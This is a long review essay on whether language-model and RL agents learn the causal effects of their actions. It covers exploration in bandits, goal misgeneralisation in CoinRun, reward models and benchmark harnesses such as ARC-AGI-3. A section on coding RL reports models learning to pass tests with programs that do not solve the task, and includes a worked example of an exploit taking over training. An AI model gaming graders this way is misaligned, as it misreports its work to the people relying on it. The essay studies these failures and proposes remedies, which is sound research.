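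The models settled on a button too early. With ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only 6.5 on average. Without written reasoning, all the models tried about a quarter of the buttons. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action earned little reward. The largest mostly avoided this repetition but still favoured the best of the few buttons it had tried. Schmied and colleagues compare the repetition to the copycat problem in imitation learning and suspect it comes from pretraining.

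They then asked the largest model to use a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound). It gives each button a score that consists of its average reward so far and a bonus for being uncertain:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

in its usual form, where t is the number of presses so far and n is how many of them were on this button. Suppose that after ten presses, one button has averaged 0.6 over eight presses and another 0.4 over two. Their scores are 1.36 and 1.92, so the method picks the second. A button that nobody has pressed comes before both.

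The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%) it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*. In most of these failures, the model worked out that it should press an untried button next and then pressed a familiar one.

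RL on the model's own reasoning and actions helped the smaller models. The share of buttons that the two-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points overall, although it fell at first. When the most common action appeared up to ten times in a row at the end of the history, the model chose it 35% of the time, down from 70% before this training. The same model also went from losing nearly every game of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent to drawing on average.

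The paper concludes that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect. The 87% and 58% figures come from the largest model, while RL was applied to the two smaller ones, where it improved exploration and reward. Those could improve because the model acts on its calculations more often, or because it learns to press new buttons without calculating anything.

Two other results suggest that the models did worse mainly because they explored too little. The largest model did almost as well as UCB when software made it try every button first. The smallest matched UCB after the researchers trained it on 32,000 records of UCB playing, whether or not the records included written calculations. Imitation was enough here because UCB's choices depended only on presses and rewards that the model could also see. Adding a reward for trying each new button also worked better than ordinary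 RL, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar gap in gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key and get through a locked door on a small grid. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's position and other facts from its internal activity, and estimated from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is then

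(value of the best action, given the estimated beliefs) − (value of the chosen action, given the same beliefs).

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported a wall in its way and walked into it anyway. This supports the idea that a model can contain information that its actions don't reflect.

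This result only partly supports Schmied and colleagues, and it doesn't show the effect of RL, because Okcu and colleagues didn't compare the model before and after training. The value estimates are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the model's choices in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. The classifiers also read the model's position less accurately after reasoning, so a clearer representation of position doesn't explain why the gap shrank.

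Written reasoning also influenced actions more here than it did with the buttons. When the researchers pasted in reasoning from a different situation, the model gave the action that matched it a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for its original choice. So language models seem to differ in how much their written conclusions affect their actions. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it's hard to say what caused the difference.

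### Learning how to find out

An agent that gets only one attempt at a task has little reason to explore, since whatever it learns comes too late to use. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) trains a model on up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong and starts again from the same position, with its notes in the prompt. The method, LaMer, rewards the first attempt for its own result plus 0.6 times that of the second and 0.36 times that of the third.

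Suppose an agent can play boldly and win half the time, but learn nothing from a loss. Or it can play in a way that reveals more, which wins only 40% of first attempts and 90% of later ones. Ordinary RL prefers the bold strategy, because it counts only the first attempt. Over three attempts, stopping after a win, the expected values are

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.695

for the bold strategy and

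0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.743

for the revealing one. If the second attempt counted for only 0.2 instead of 0.6, the bold strategy would win again.

The comparison was with ordinary RL on the same model, Qwen3-4B, with the same number of attempts per update. These are the percentages solved within one and within three attempts, with the best of the four ordinary RL methods in each case:

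| | RL, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | RL, three attempts | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, where the agent can't see everything at the start, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect if it gives up some early successes to gain information. In Sokoban the whole puzzle is visible from the start, so the gain must come from learning how to use a failed attempt, not from uncovering hidden facts. The paper also reports that LaMer generalises better than ordinary RL to harder and unfamiliar tasks.

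The method needs an environment that can be reset. Without one, an agent could still explore a copy of the live system, or harmlessly explore the live system itself, before it is given a task.

In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) have an agent probe an unfamiliar website before it receives any task. They describe two ways knowledge from pretraining can fail on a travel site. The agent may misunderstand the interface, looking for a "Search" button when the site calls it "Go". Or it may find the button but wrongly predict what clicking it will do, expecting a list of flights when the site instead opens a window to confirm the date.

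The researchers address each problem separately. For names and formats, they use a small set of numbers inside the model to shift its word choices towards the words on the current page. They update these numbers at every step by having the model predict the text it has just received, and reset them after each task.

To find the effects of actions, a language model invents website visitors with different aims, such as a first-time user who wants to see what happens if she searches without a date. An agent plays these visitors and writes a rule for each change it observes, for example that clicking "Go" opens a calendar. Another model removes trivial and repeated rules, and the rest go into the prompt for later tasks. Exploration takes ten sessions per site and needs no demonstrations or rewards.

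Both remedies helped on websites and in tests of function calling. The largest reported gain came from the rules about effects. They raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 2% to 23%, or from about one task to eleven, on the 48 tasks in the WebArena benchmark that involve several websites. The model's weights stayed the same, so it can't have become a generally better agent. The rules gave it information about these sites that it lacked before, beyond the button names already visible on the pages.

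### Which comparisons separate the explanations

These comparisons help to distinguish causal knowledge from a familiar interface and from better use of pretraining:

| Comparison | Study | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with and without the results of actions | Zhang and colleagues | Whether the results matter, or just the extra reasoning |
| Same game, new vocabulary | Wang and colleagues | Whether the agent depends on familiar symbols |
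| Payoffs that contradict the names | Wang and colleagues | Whether the agent relies on what pretraining suggests |
| Calculating the right action and taking it | Schmied and colleagues | Whether the agent fails to use what it has worked out |
| Same model with and without rules about a site | Chen, Liu and colleagues | Whether knowing the effects of actions helps |

The AppWorld study has no comparison of this kind. Its new apps change both the names and the effects of functions at once, so success on them shows that something transferred, but not what. LaMer's comparison with ordinary RL shows that the agent makes better use of several attempts, but doesn't show what it learns from each.

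A sharper test would use two altered copies of the sandbox. In the first, the commands have new names but do the same things. An agent that had learned only the interface would do badly there. In the second, the commands keep their names, but a restart now also empties the order queue. An agent that knows how queues and orders work could adjust after seeing this happen once, while one that had learned only which commands usually earn reward would need to practise again.

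### Causal models against generic predictors

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) makes a related comparison in small artificial systems where the true effects of every action are known. This is the most direct test of whether a causal model helps an agent predict the effects of its actions, but it doesn't involve language models.

Each system has ten or twenty variables that influence one another with a delay of one step. On about half of the steps in the training data, an action sets a randomly chosen variable to a random value. The learner sees each action and a slightly noisy copy of the whole state, so even a generic predictor could in principle learn the right effects from enough data, as Schulte and Poupart's condition implies.

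The causal model has a separate small network for each variable, learns which other variables influence it, and treats an action as setting a variable directly. The three generic predictors take the state and the action together and predict all the variables at once. An agent uses one of these models to choose among six actions. It rejects any action that the model predicts will push a safety variable over a limit within three steps. From the remaining actions, it picks the one that best serves its goal. If none remains, it does nothing.

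Madapathi tested the agents with actions that set one variable, as in training, and with actions that set two at once, which never occurred in training. Ten variables give 45 such pairs. A model with a separate mechanism for each variable can combine what it has learned about each one, whereas a generic predictor's predictions may not extend to pairs.

The table compares the causal model with the best generic predictor on three of the ten-variable systems. A score of 0 means as few safety violations as an agent that knows the true system would commit, and a score of 1 means as many as an agent that expects its actions to have no effect would commit.

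| Training steps | One variable, causal | One variable, generic | Two variables, causal | Two variables, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The causal model's safety advantage was small for familiar kinds of action at every data size, but it was large for new pairs and persisted with twenty times as much data. The amount of data had more effect on prediction accuracy. With 500 steps, the causal model's error was between a fifth and two fifths of the generic predictors'. It had not yet learned which variables influence which, so its advantage at that size came from keeping the mechanisms separate and handling actions correctly.

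Part of the causal model's advantage came from how the models handled actions. Madapathi also tested the generic predictors with a program that gave them the variables each action sets and the values it sets them to. Across all five ten-variable systems, with 10,000 training steps, this cut the best predictor's score on new pairs from 0.40 to 0.28, compared with 0.18 for the causal model. Information about an action's direct effects therefore closed about half of the gap. The rest reflects how well the models had learned the indirect effects. For single variables, the remaining difference was within the noise.

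An earlier version of the paper shows why such controls matter. It claimed that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a small transformer. Madapathi has withdrawn the claim because the causal model in that version had learned that no variable influenced any other. The task could be solved just by knowing that a variable takes the value it is set to, and the transformer had failed mainly because the dangerous values lay outside its training range. With values inside that range, its violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

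The new systems still strongly favour the causal model, since they follow the same kind of rules that it assumes. The causal model is also given the right variables, whereas a repair agent gets logs and error messages and has to work out that it should track variables such as memory and queue length. When Madapathi made the causal model learn its own variables from the observations, its score on single-variable actions worsened from 0.25 to 0.68, which was worse than that of every generic predictor. It had linked the actions to internal variables that didn't match the real ones.

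A version that learned its own variables did much better, at 0.20, when it kept all possible links between them and trained on data that also showed what a different action would have led to at the same moment, with the same random disturbances. Only a simulator can supply such data, because it can replay the moment with everything else unchanged. Developers could do this for a repair agent in a sandbox by restoring the same faulty state in two copies, then trying a restart in one and a rollback in the other.

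## Experiments on shortcuts that survive training by feedback

Practice can't correct a shortcut that gets as much reward as the intended behaviour throughout training, such as following a red banner that always matches the memory graph. The clearest demonstration comes from a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward is for collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, and it learned to reach the coin reliably.

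They then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw score can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent may have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

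Langosco and colleagues also looked at the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So a single training run produced two different shortcuts, "move right" in the policy and "reach the wall" in the critic.

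### Why more practice wouldn't have helped

The agent chose its own actions, the reward was correct and the coin was on the screen, so none of the problems with the engineers' logs apply here. It even learned something true about interventions, because running right did lead to the reward in those levels.

But the agent controlled only its own movements, not the coin's position, and reaching the coin ended the level, so it never saw the far right without a coin, or a coin anywhere else. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every level, and another 200 million steps of the same training would not have rewarded one over the other.

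The agent could not vary the coin's position itself, so the experimenters had to. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of such levels, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, ignoring the coin reduces its training reward by less than 1%. Over 200 million steps, that small difference was enough to change what the agent learned.

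*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the position differently, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. That agent could handle coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

But 2% is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner. The agent performed better as they gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be, but it kept relying on the location until the area was quite large.

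### Which shortcut an agent learns, and how long it lasts

When two rules earn the same reward, which one an agent learns depends on its network and training algorithm. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a similar game. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in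 about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

Most of these agents were trained on one object and then on another. After the second stage, they still sought what they had learned to seek in the first, even when it no longer brought a reward. An old goal could also interfere with learning a new one. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings learned to value the ring shape much less than one that had started with black crosses, because going to red already worked. This suggests that varying the training levels from the start may be better than adding variation once a shortcut has formed, though Brown and Young didn't test that directly.

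A language model's shortcuts may come from pretraining. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent in small grid worlds. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but it was also drawn to objects such as keys when they served no purpose. The paper conjectures that the model associates keys with progress because of how games usually work. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned a similar habit from practice alone. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth having. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

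### Searching for the situations where a shortcut fails

Developers often don't know which shortcut an agent is using, so they can't just move the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to automatically find levels that reveal the shortcut.

They first prove that ordinary training can fail to remove the shortcut. Let α be the share of training levels in which the shortcut and the intended goal require different behavior, and let rewards range from 0 to 1. An agent that always follows the shortcut loses at most α in average reward. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the shortcut. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and in CoinRun, training did respond to a loss of under 1%.

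Their alternative is to let an adversary choose the levels with the highest regret, the gap between the agent's reward and that of the best possible policy. A mouse that always runs to the corner may lose only 1% of the possible reward on average, but nearly all of it in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. The adversary picks more of those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. In theory, if some policy is optimal in all the available levels, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has regret of at most ε under any mix of them. In grid worlds, practical versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the shortcut.

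The method needs a simulator that can produce levels that expose the shortcut, and a reward that is correct in those levels. If the misleading red banner in a repair sandbox always agrees with the memory graph, the adversary has no such levels to choose from.

### Can a reward tell a shortcut from causal reasoning?

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Chang (2026) makes the general claim that rewards for correct outcomes can't distinguish a shortcut from causal reasoning. An agent that succeeds with a wrong causal model gets the same reward as one that succeeds with the right model, so each success with the wrong model reinforces it.

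In Chang's example, 70% of packages on red shelves fall, because the red shelves are near a busy loading dock. On a red shelf away from the dock, only 10% would fall. An agent could earn a reward for each package that stays up. If all the red shelves are at the dock and no other shelves are, "avoid red" and "avoid the dock" lead to the same placements and the same reward, so Chang is right that the reward can't distinguish them.

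Suppose the agent can now repaint the shelves. If it blames the colour, it paints the shelves at the dock blue and leaves the packages there, where 70% still fall. If it blames the dock, it moves the packages and only 10% fall. Ordinary RL will favour the agent that blames the dock. So the claim holds where the shortcut and the mechanism earn the same reward, but not for outcome rewards in general. The repair agent likewise unlearned its preference for restarts only from its own successes and failures.

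Chang's proposed measure is *epistemic regret*, which compares what the agent's causal model predicts for an action with what happens. (It is unrelated to the regret in Richens and Everitt's theorems, which is a loss of score.) If the agent puts packages on a red shelf away from the dock, expects 70% to fall and sees 10% fall, the regret is

0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.9) = 1.03.

Most of the packages stayed up, so the reward gives no sign of trouble, but the prediction was badly wrong. The proposed training objective adds this quantity to the usual one:

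loss = task loss + λ × epistemic regret + μ × inconsistency of the causal graph,

where λ and μ set the weights.

This is useful when the agent can observe more than the reward reflects. It doesn't help in CoinRun, though. The agent can predict a reward for running right and then receive it, so its epistemic regret is zero until somebody moves the coin. Chang proves that a wrong causal model can't reach zero loss, but the loss in that proof includes errors about interventions in general, and an agent can only check its predictions for the interventions it makes.

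The evidence for the remedy is also weak. In a simulation with a hidden common cause, a learner using outcome rewards gave a non-existent causal link a final probability of 0.989, compared with 0.015 for a learner using the new method. But the first learner's estimates for the two real links ended at exactly 0.300 in all 20 runs, which suggests its update rule never changed them.

The tests on language models involved prompting, not training. Six models judged 1,360 causal claims, all of them false. The share they wrongly accepted ranged from 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a program that always said no would have made no mistakes. Chang then asked models to reconsider their errors, either with "Are you sure?" or by telling them that they had been wrong and naming the flaw, which he took from the benchmark's own answers. A later experiment tested the two parts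 of the second prompt separately, with criticism from another model that hadn't seen those answers. These are the percentages of errors corrected:

| | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "Are you sure?" | 31.4 | 24.5 |
| First experiment: told it was wrong, with criticism based on the answers | 90.5 | 77.6 |
| Later experiment: "Are you sure?" | 53.5 | 93.8 |
| Later experiment: told it was wrong, no criticism | 81.8 | 84.5 |
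| Later experiment: told it was wrong, with criticism made without the answers | 84.7 | 91.4 |
| Later experiment: only the criticism made without the answers | 55.9 | 93.1 |

In the later experiment, simply telling GPT-4 Turbo that it was wrong produced most of the gain, and the criticism added little. When the model wasn't told it was wrong, the causal content of the criticism mattered: equally detailed criticism without causal content corrected only 34.5% of errors. GPT-5.2's error rate rose from 3.7% in the earlier experiment to about 99% in the later one, even though the prompt and scoring were the same. The paper suggests that the model behind the interface may have changed, and warns against comparing absolute rates across the two experiments. These results don't show that training with epistemic regret would remove shortcuts from a language model.

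### Learning what satisfies the grader

Coding suits RL training of language models because software can test programs automatically. But a model can earn reward without doing the task if it finds a way to pass the tests with a program that doesn't work.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) separates the reward used in training from the true reward, which measures whether the model solved the problem. Some but not all models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When the cheating began, the true reward stopped rising in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

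The policy gradient helps to explain why cheating can take over suddenly in one model and never appear in another. Take a model that solves 30% of problems honestly and tries an exploit 1% of the time. The exploit passes the tests 95% of the time but never solves the problem. With the update rule from the repair example, the results are:

| Updates | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass the tests | Problems solved |
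|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 10 | 3% | 32% | 29% |
| 15 | 8% | 35% | 28% |
| 18 | 43% | 58% | 17% |
| 20 | 92% | 90% | 2% |

Little seems to change in the first ten updates. After twenty, training looks like a great success to someone who sees only the test results. This process doesn't start if the model never happens to find the exploit.

The models in *Countdown-Code* also went on to cheat on problems they hadn't trained on, including HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and, less often, harder problems from LeetCode. The paper attributes the lower rate to the difficulty of cheating successfully on the LeetCode problems. This is plausible, because the rate counts only answers that passed the visible tests, not failed attempts to cheat.

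It's usually hard to tell whether a model cheated or found an unusual solution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) avoids this difficulty by giving models tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program that follows the instructions can't pass. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b by RL in coding environments that it could exploit. Some versions had already gone through character training, which is meant to give a model stable values or rules of conduct, but this didn't prevent reward hacking.

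*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) labels hacks with an automatic criterion, in a study with 1,461 training problems and 163 held-out ones. The researchers read 400 submissions that the criterion had flagged, and all 400 were hacks. Probably fewer than 1% of flagged submissions are therefore mislabeled, but reading only flagged submissions doesn't show how many hacks the criterion missed.

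These models aren't necessarily confused about causes. In CoinRun, the agent's reward falls when the coin moves, because the game never rewarded going right in itself. A model that exploits a coding test, by contrast, continues to earn reward on new problems because it has learned which submissions cause the grader to report success. It may have excellent causal knowledge of the scoring process. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't rule out such exploits, since it requires a sufficiently robust agent to know what influences its score, and in training the score comes from the grader.

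More practice against the same grader will therefore make the problem worse. The remedy is to change the grader, for instance with hidden tests that the model can't see or influence. How good these have to be depends on the difficulty of the task. If a second check catches a share c of the exploits that pass the visible tests and gives them no reward, the exploit stops paying when

0.95 × (1 − c) < 0.30,

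which requires the check to catch more than 68% of them. If the model can solve only 5% of the problems honestly, the check has to catch about 95%. If caught exploits lose a point instead of scoring zero, catching 34% and 47% is enough. But developers usually face more than one exploit, and training will then favour whichever one the check misses.

Changing the grader could also show what a model has learned. Researchers could take a model that relies on one exploit, block that exploit, and leave a different one open. A model that had learned only a habit would keep trying the blocked exploit, while one that had learned how the grader works might soon find the open one.

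### Reward models that are confused themselves

For many tasks, no program can check the answer. For these tasks, developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise that if the reward model is a good proxy for the true goal, a policy that scores higher on the proxy should also do better on the goal.

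The reward model learns from a record of comparisons, much as a pretrained model learns from text. Suppose half of the recorded answers come from careful writers, who are right 90% of the time and write long answers 80% of the time. The other half come from careless writers, who are right 40% of the time and write long answers 20% of the time. Long answers are then right 80% of the time and short ones 50%, so a reward model can predict people's preferences fairly well from length alone. A policy trained on its scores will learn to pad its answers, which reliably raises the score but doesn't make any answer more correct. The policy learns from the results of its own actions, but the reward model that scores them has learned only from observation.

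In a systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features correlated with the right ones, errors in the stated preferences and incomplete information about the situation could all make the learned reward worse. Policies trained on a misidentified reward moved into situations that the comparisons hadn't covered, where they received high predicted rewards but low true ones. One remedy is therefore to collect new comparisons of the policy's own answers. If those answers are all long, for example, length no longer helps to predict which one people prefer.

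That isn't possible if the comparisons are fixed in advance, as in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). The paper defines *reward confusion* as causal confusion that arises during reward learning, and connects it to CoinRun. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the far right, so a person comparing recordings will always prefer those in which the character reaches it. No number of these comparisons can show whether the person cares about the coin or the location.

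A single well-chosen comparison can settle which goal an agent should pursue. Armstrong and colleagues let their trained agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. Their method then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin, with a picture of what each would count as success. A person only had to pick the right picture. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued the average of both rewards, without the person's answer, reached 65.42%. The method is proprietary, and the result comes from a single game with only two plausible goals.

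## Current agents in unfamiliar tests and in use

Researchers who train a small agent themselves know what it has practised, but outsiders seldom know this about the best current models because developers don't describe the training in detail. Outsiders can still observe how these models perform in unfamiliar settings, such as new games, long software tasks and, in one case, an office shop.

### Games without instructions

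ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In one game, clicking on certain spots lengthens, shortens or turns coloured parts. The player has to find out which spot does what by clicking, and each click is an intervention whose result appears on the screen.

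ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier tests, supply finished examples of a rule, which the solver then applies to a new case. A model that does well on them can infer a rule from evidence that somebody else selected. In ARC-AGI-3 it has to get the evidence itself. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, in percent, for some of the models released up to November 2026:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
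|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (October) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Inkling 2 Small infers most rules correctly from given examples but makes almost no progress when it has to discover them. So being able to infer rules from examples doesn't guarantee being able to discover them, although some of the difference may be due to how much of the game a model can remember.

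The best score rose quickly. At launch it was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for the next models. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% about two weeks later. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

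The last increase is a little smaller than it looks, because ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at its "high" reasoning setting, while Astra's 62.7% came from its maximum setting. Astra scored 54.8% at "high", though the two companies' settings may not be equivalent.

### Why 99.9% is a different measurement

Astra also has a score of 99.9%, from a different *harness*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, carries out its moves and determines what it can still see from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two of them. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These are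 Astra's scores in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In September, a comparison between a score of 99.9% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% circulated widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, and adds that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistaken comparison. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) is stricter. It treats even a changed game description or a missing image as a different environment, and compares agents only when these details are the same.

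OpenAI had already found how much memory matters. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI let the same model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires a standard set-up without any company's special settings.

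Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when it should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain therefore probably came from keeping a usable record of the game. Without one, a player has to relearn which control turns which part, however well it reasons.

Only the Standard harness shows how far Astra has advanced over earlier models. But the Provider Adapter seems more relevant to whether a current agent can learn unfamiliar mechanics at all, because a company that deploys an agent would normally let it use its full memory.

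The November scores don't extend the series from 0.50% to 62.7% either. *Results* doesn't name the harness used for GPT-6.2 (100.00%), Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) or Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%), and the 99.95% it lists for GPT-6 is evidently the Provider Adapter result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* confirms that published scores may come from either harness. The November scores do suggest that models from three companies can now complete nearly all of these games efficiently under at least one set-up.

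### Working out the rules or trying everything

A program can win some games by trying every action on every screen, without understanding what the objects are. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview of the benchmark in which the final tests allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. A game with 5,000 different screens and six possible actions on each has 30,000 combinations. Even if it takes three steps on average to get back to an untried one, a program that keeps a map can try them all in 90,000 steps and find the winning path.

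That is why the number of actions matters as well as winning. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Trying every possible action can't explain such results. ARC Prize had expected people to keep finishing the games in fewer actions than AI, even after AI could finish them.

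Astra's notes also suggest that it had learned mechanisms. In the game with the coloured parts, it recorded which spot turned a part and which lengthened one, and wrote plans that put several of these changes in order. A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its actions, as the Sokoban experiments showed. But in the Standard harness, the model carries forward only its notes, so anything it used from earlier turns must have passed through them.

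Tools make the results harder to interpret. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, predict the guards' patrols, and check those predictions against what happened. ARC Prize (2026) reports that a Tufa Labs entry won a milestone prize with a small open model that played the games through Python code. A program that predicts patrols is a model of how the game works, so using tools doesn't mean an agent lacks causal knowledge. However, a route-finding program can make up for a rough understanding by checking thousands of routes, and the human testers had no such help. ARC Prize therefore credits the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together.

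These results appear to show that a model first trained to predict text can learn what its actions do, at least in games of this kind. But the games leave out a lot. ARC Prize itself notes that their mechanics are deterministic and closed-ended. One careful trial can therefore settle what an action does in a given situation, whereas a repair agent may need hundreds of restarts before it sees one destroy the database. A bad move in the games adds a few extra actions but does no lasting damage. The games also have no other player who learns how Astra plays and changes tactics between games. Developers could practise on the public games for months, so the scores are better evidence about new games in this style than about new environments in general.

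### How long a task can be

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers work closer to what companies use agents for. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, gives agents over a hundred software tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It isn't how long the agent can work, since an agent may finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes.

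In its January update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the comparison.

If agents could never recover from early mistakes, results like these would require very high accuracy. If a five-hour task takes 500 commands, an agent that finishes half of such tasks without a mistake can make only about one mistake in 720 commands. An agent that makes mistakes more often and still finishes half must be noticing and correcting at least some of them. Either way, the T² bound for plain imitation is a poor description of these agents, whose training includes much more than imitation.

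The horizon doesn't show how an agent succeeds. Software gives unusually good feedback. The agent can run a program, read the error message and try again, usually in a sandbox where failure does no harm. An agent that immediately sees why a program crashes gets the same credit as one that tries eight changes until the error message disappears, provided both pass the final tests. Success on these tasks is therefore evidence that agents can act and recover, but only weak evidence that they know what caused the faults they fix.

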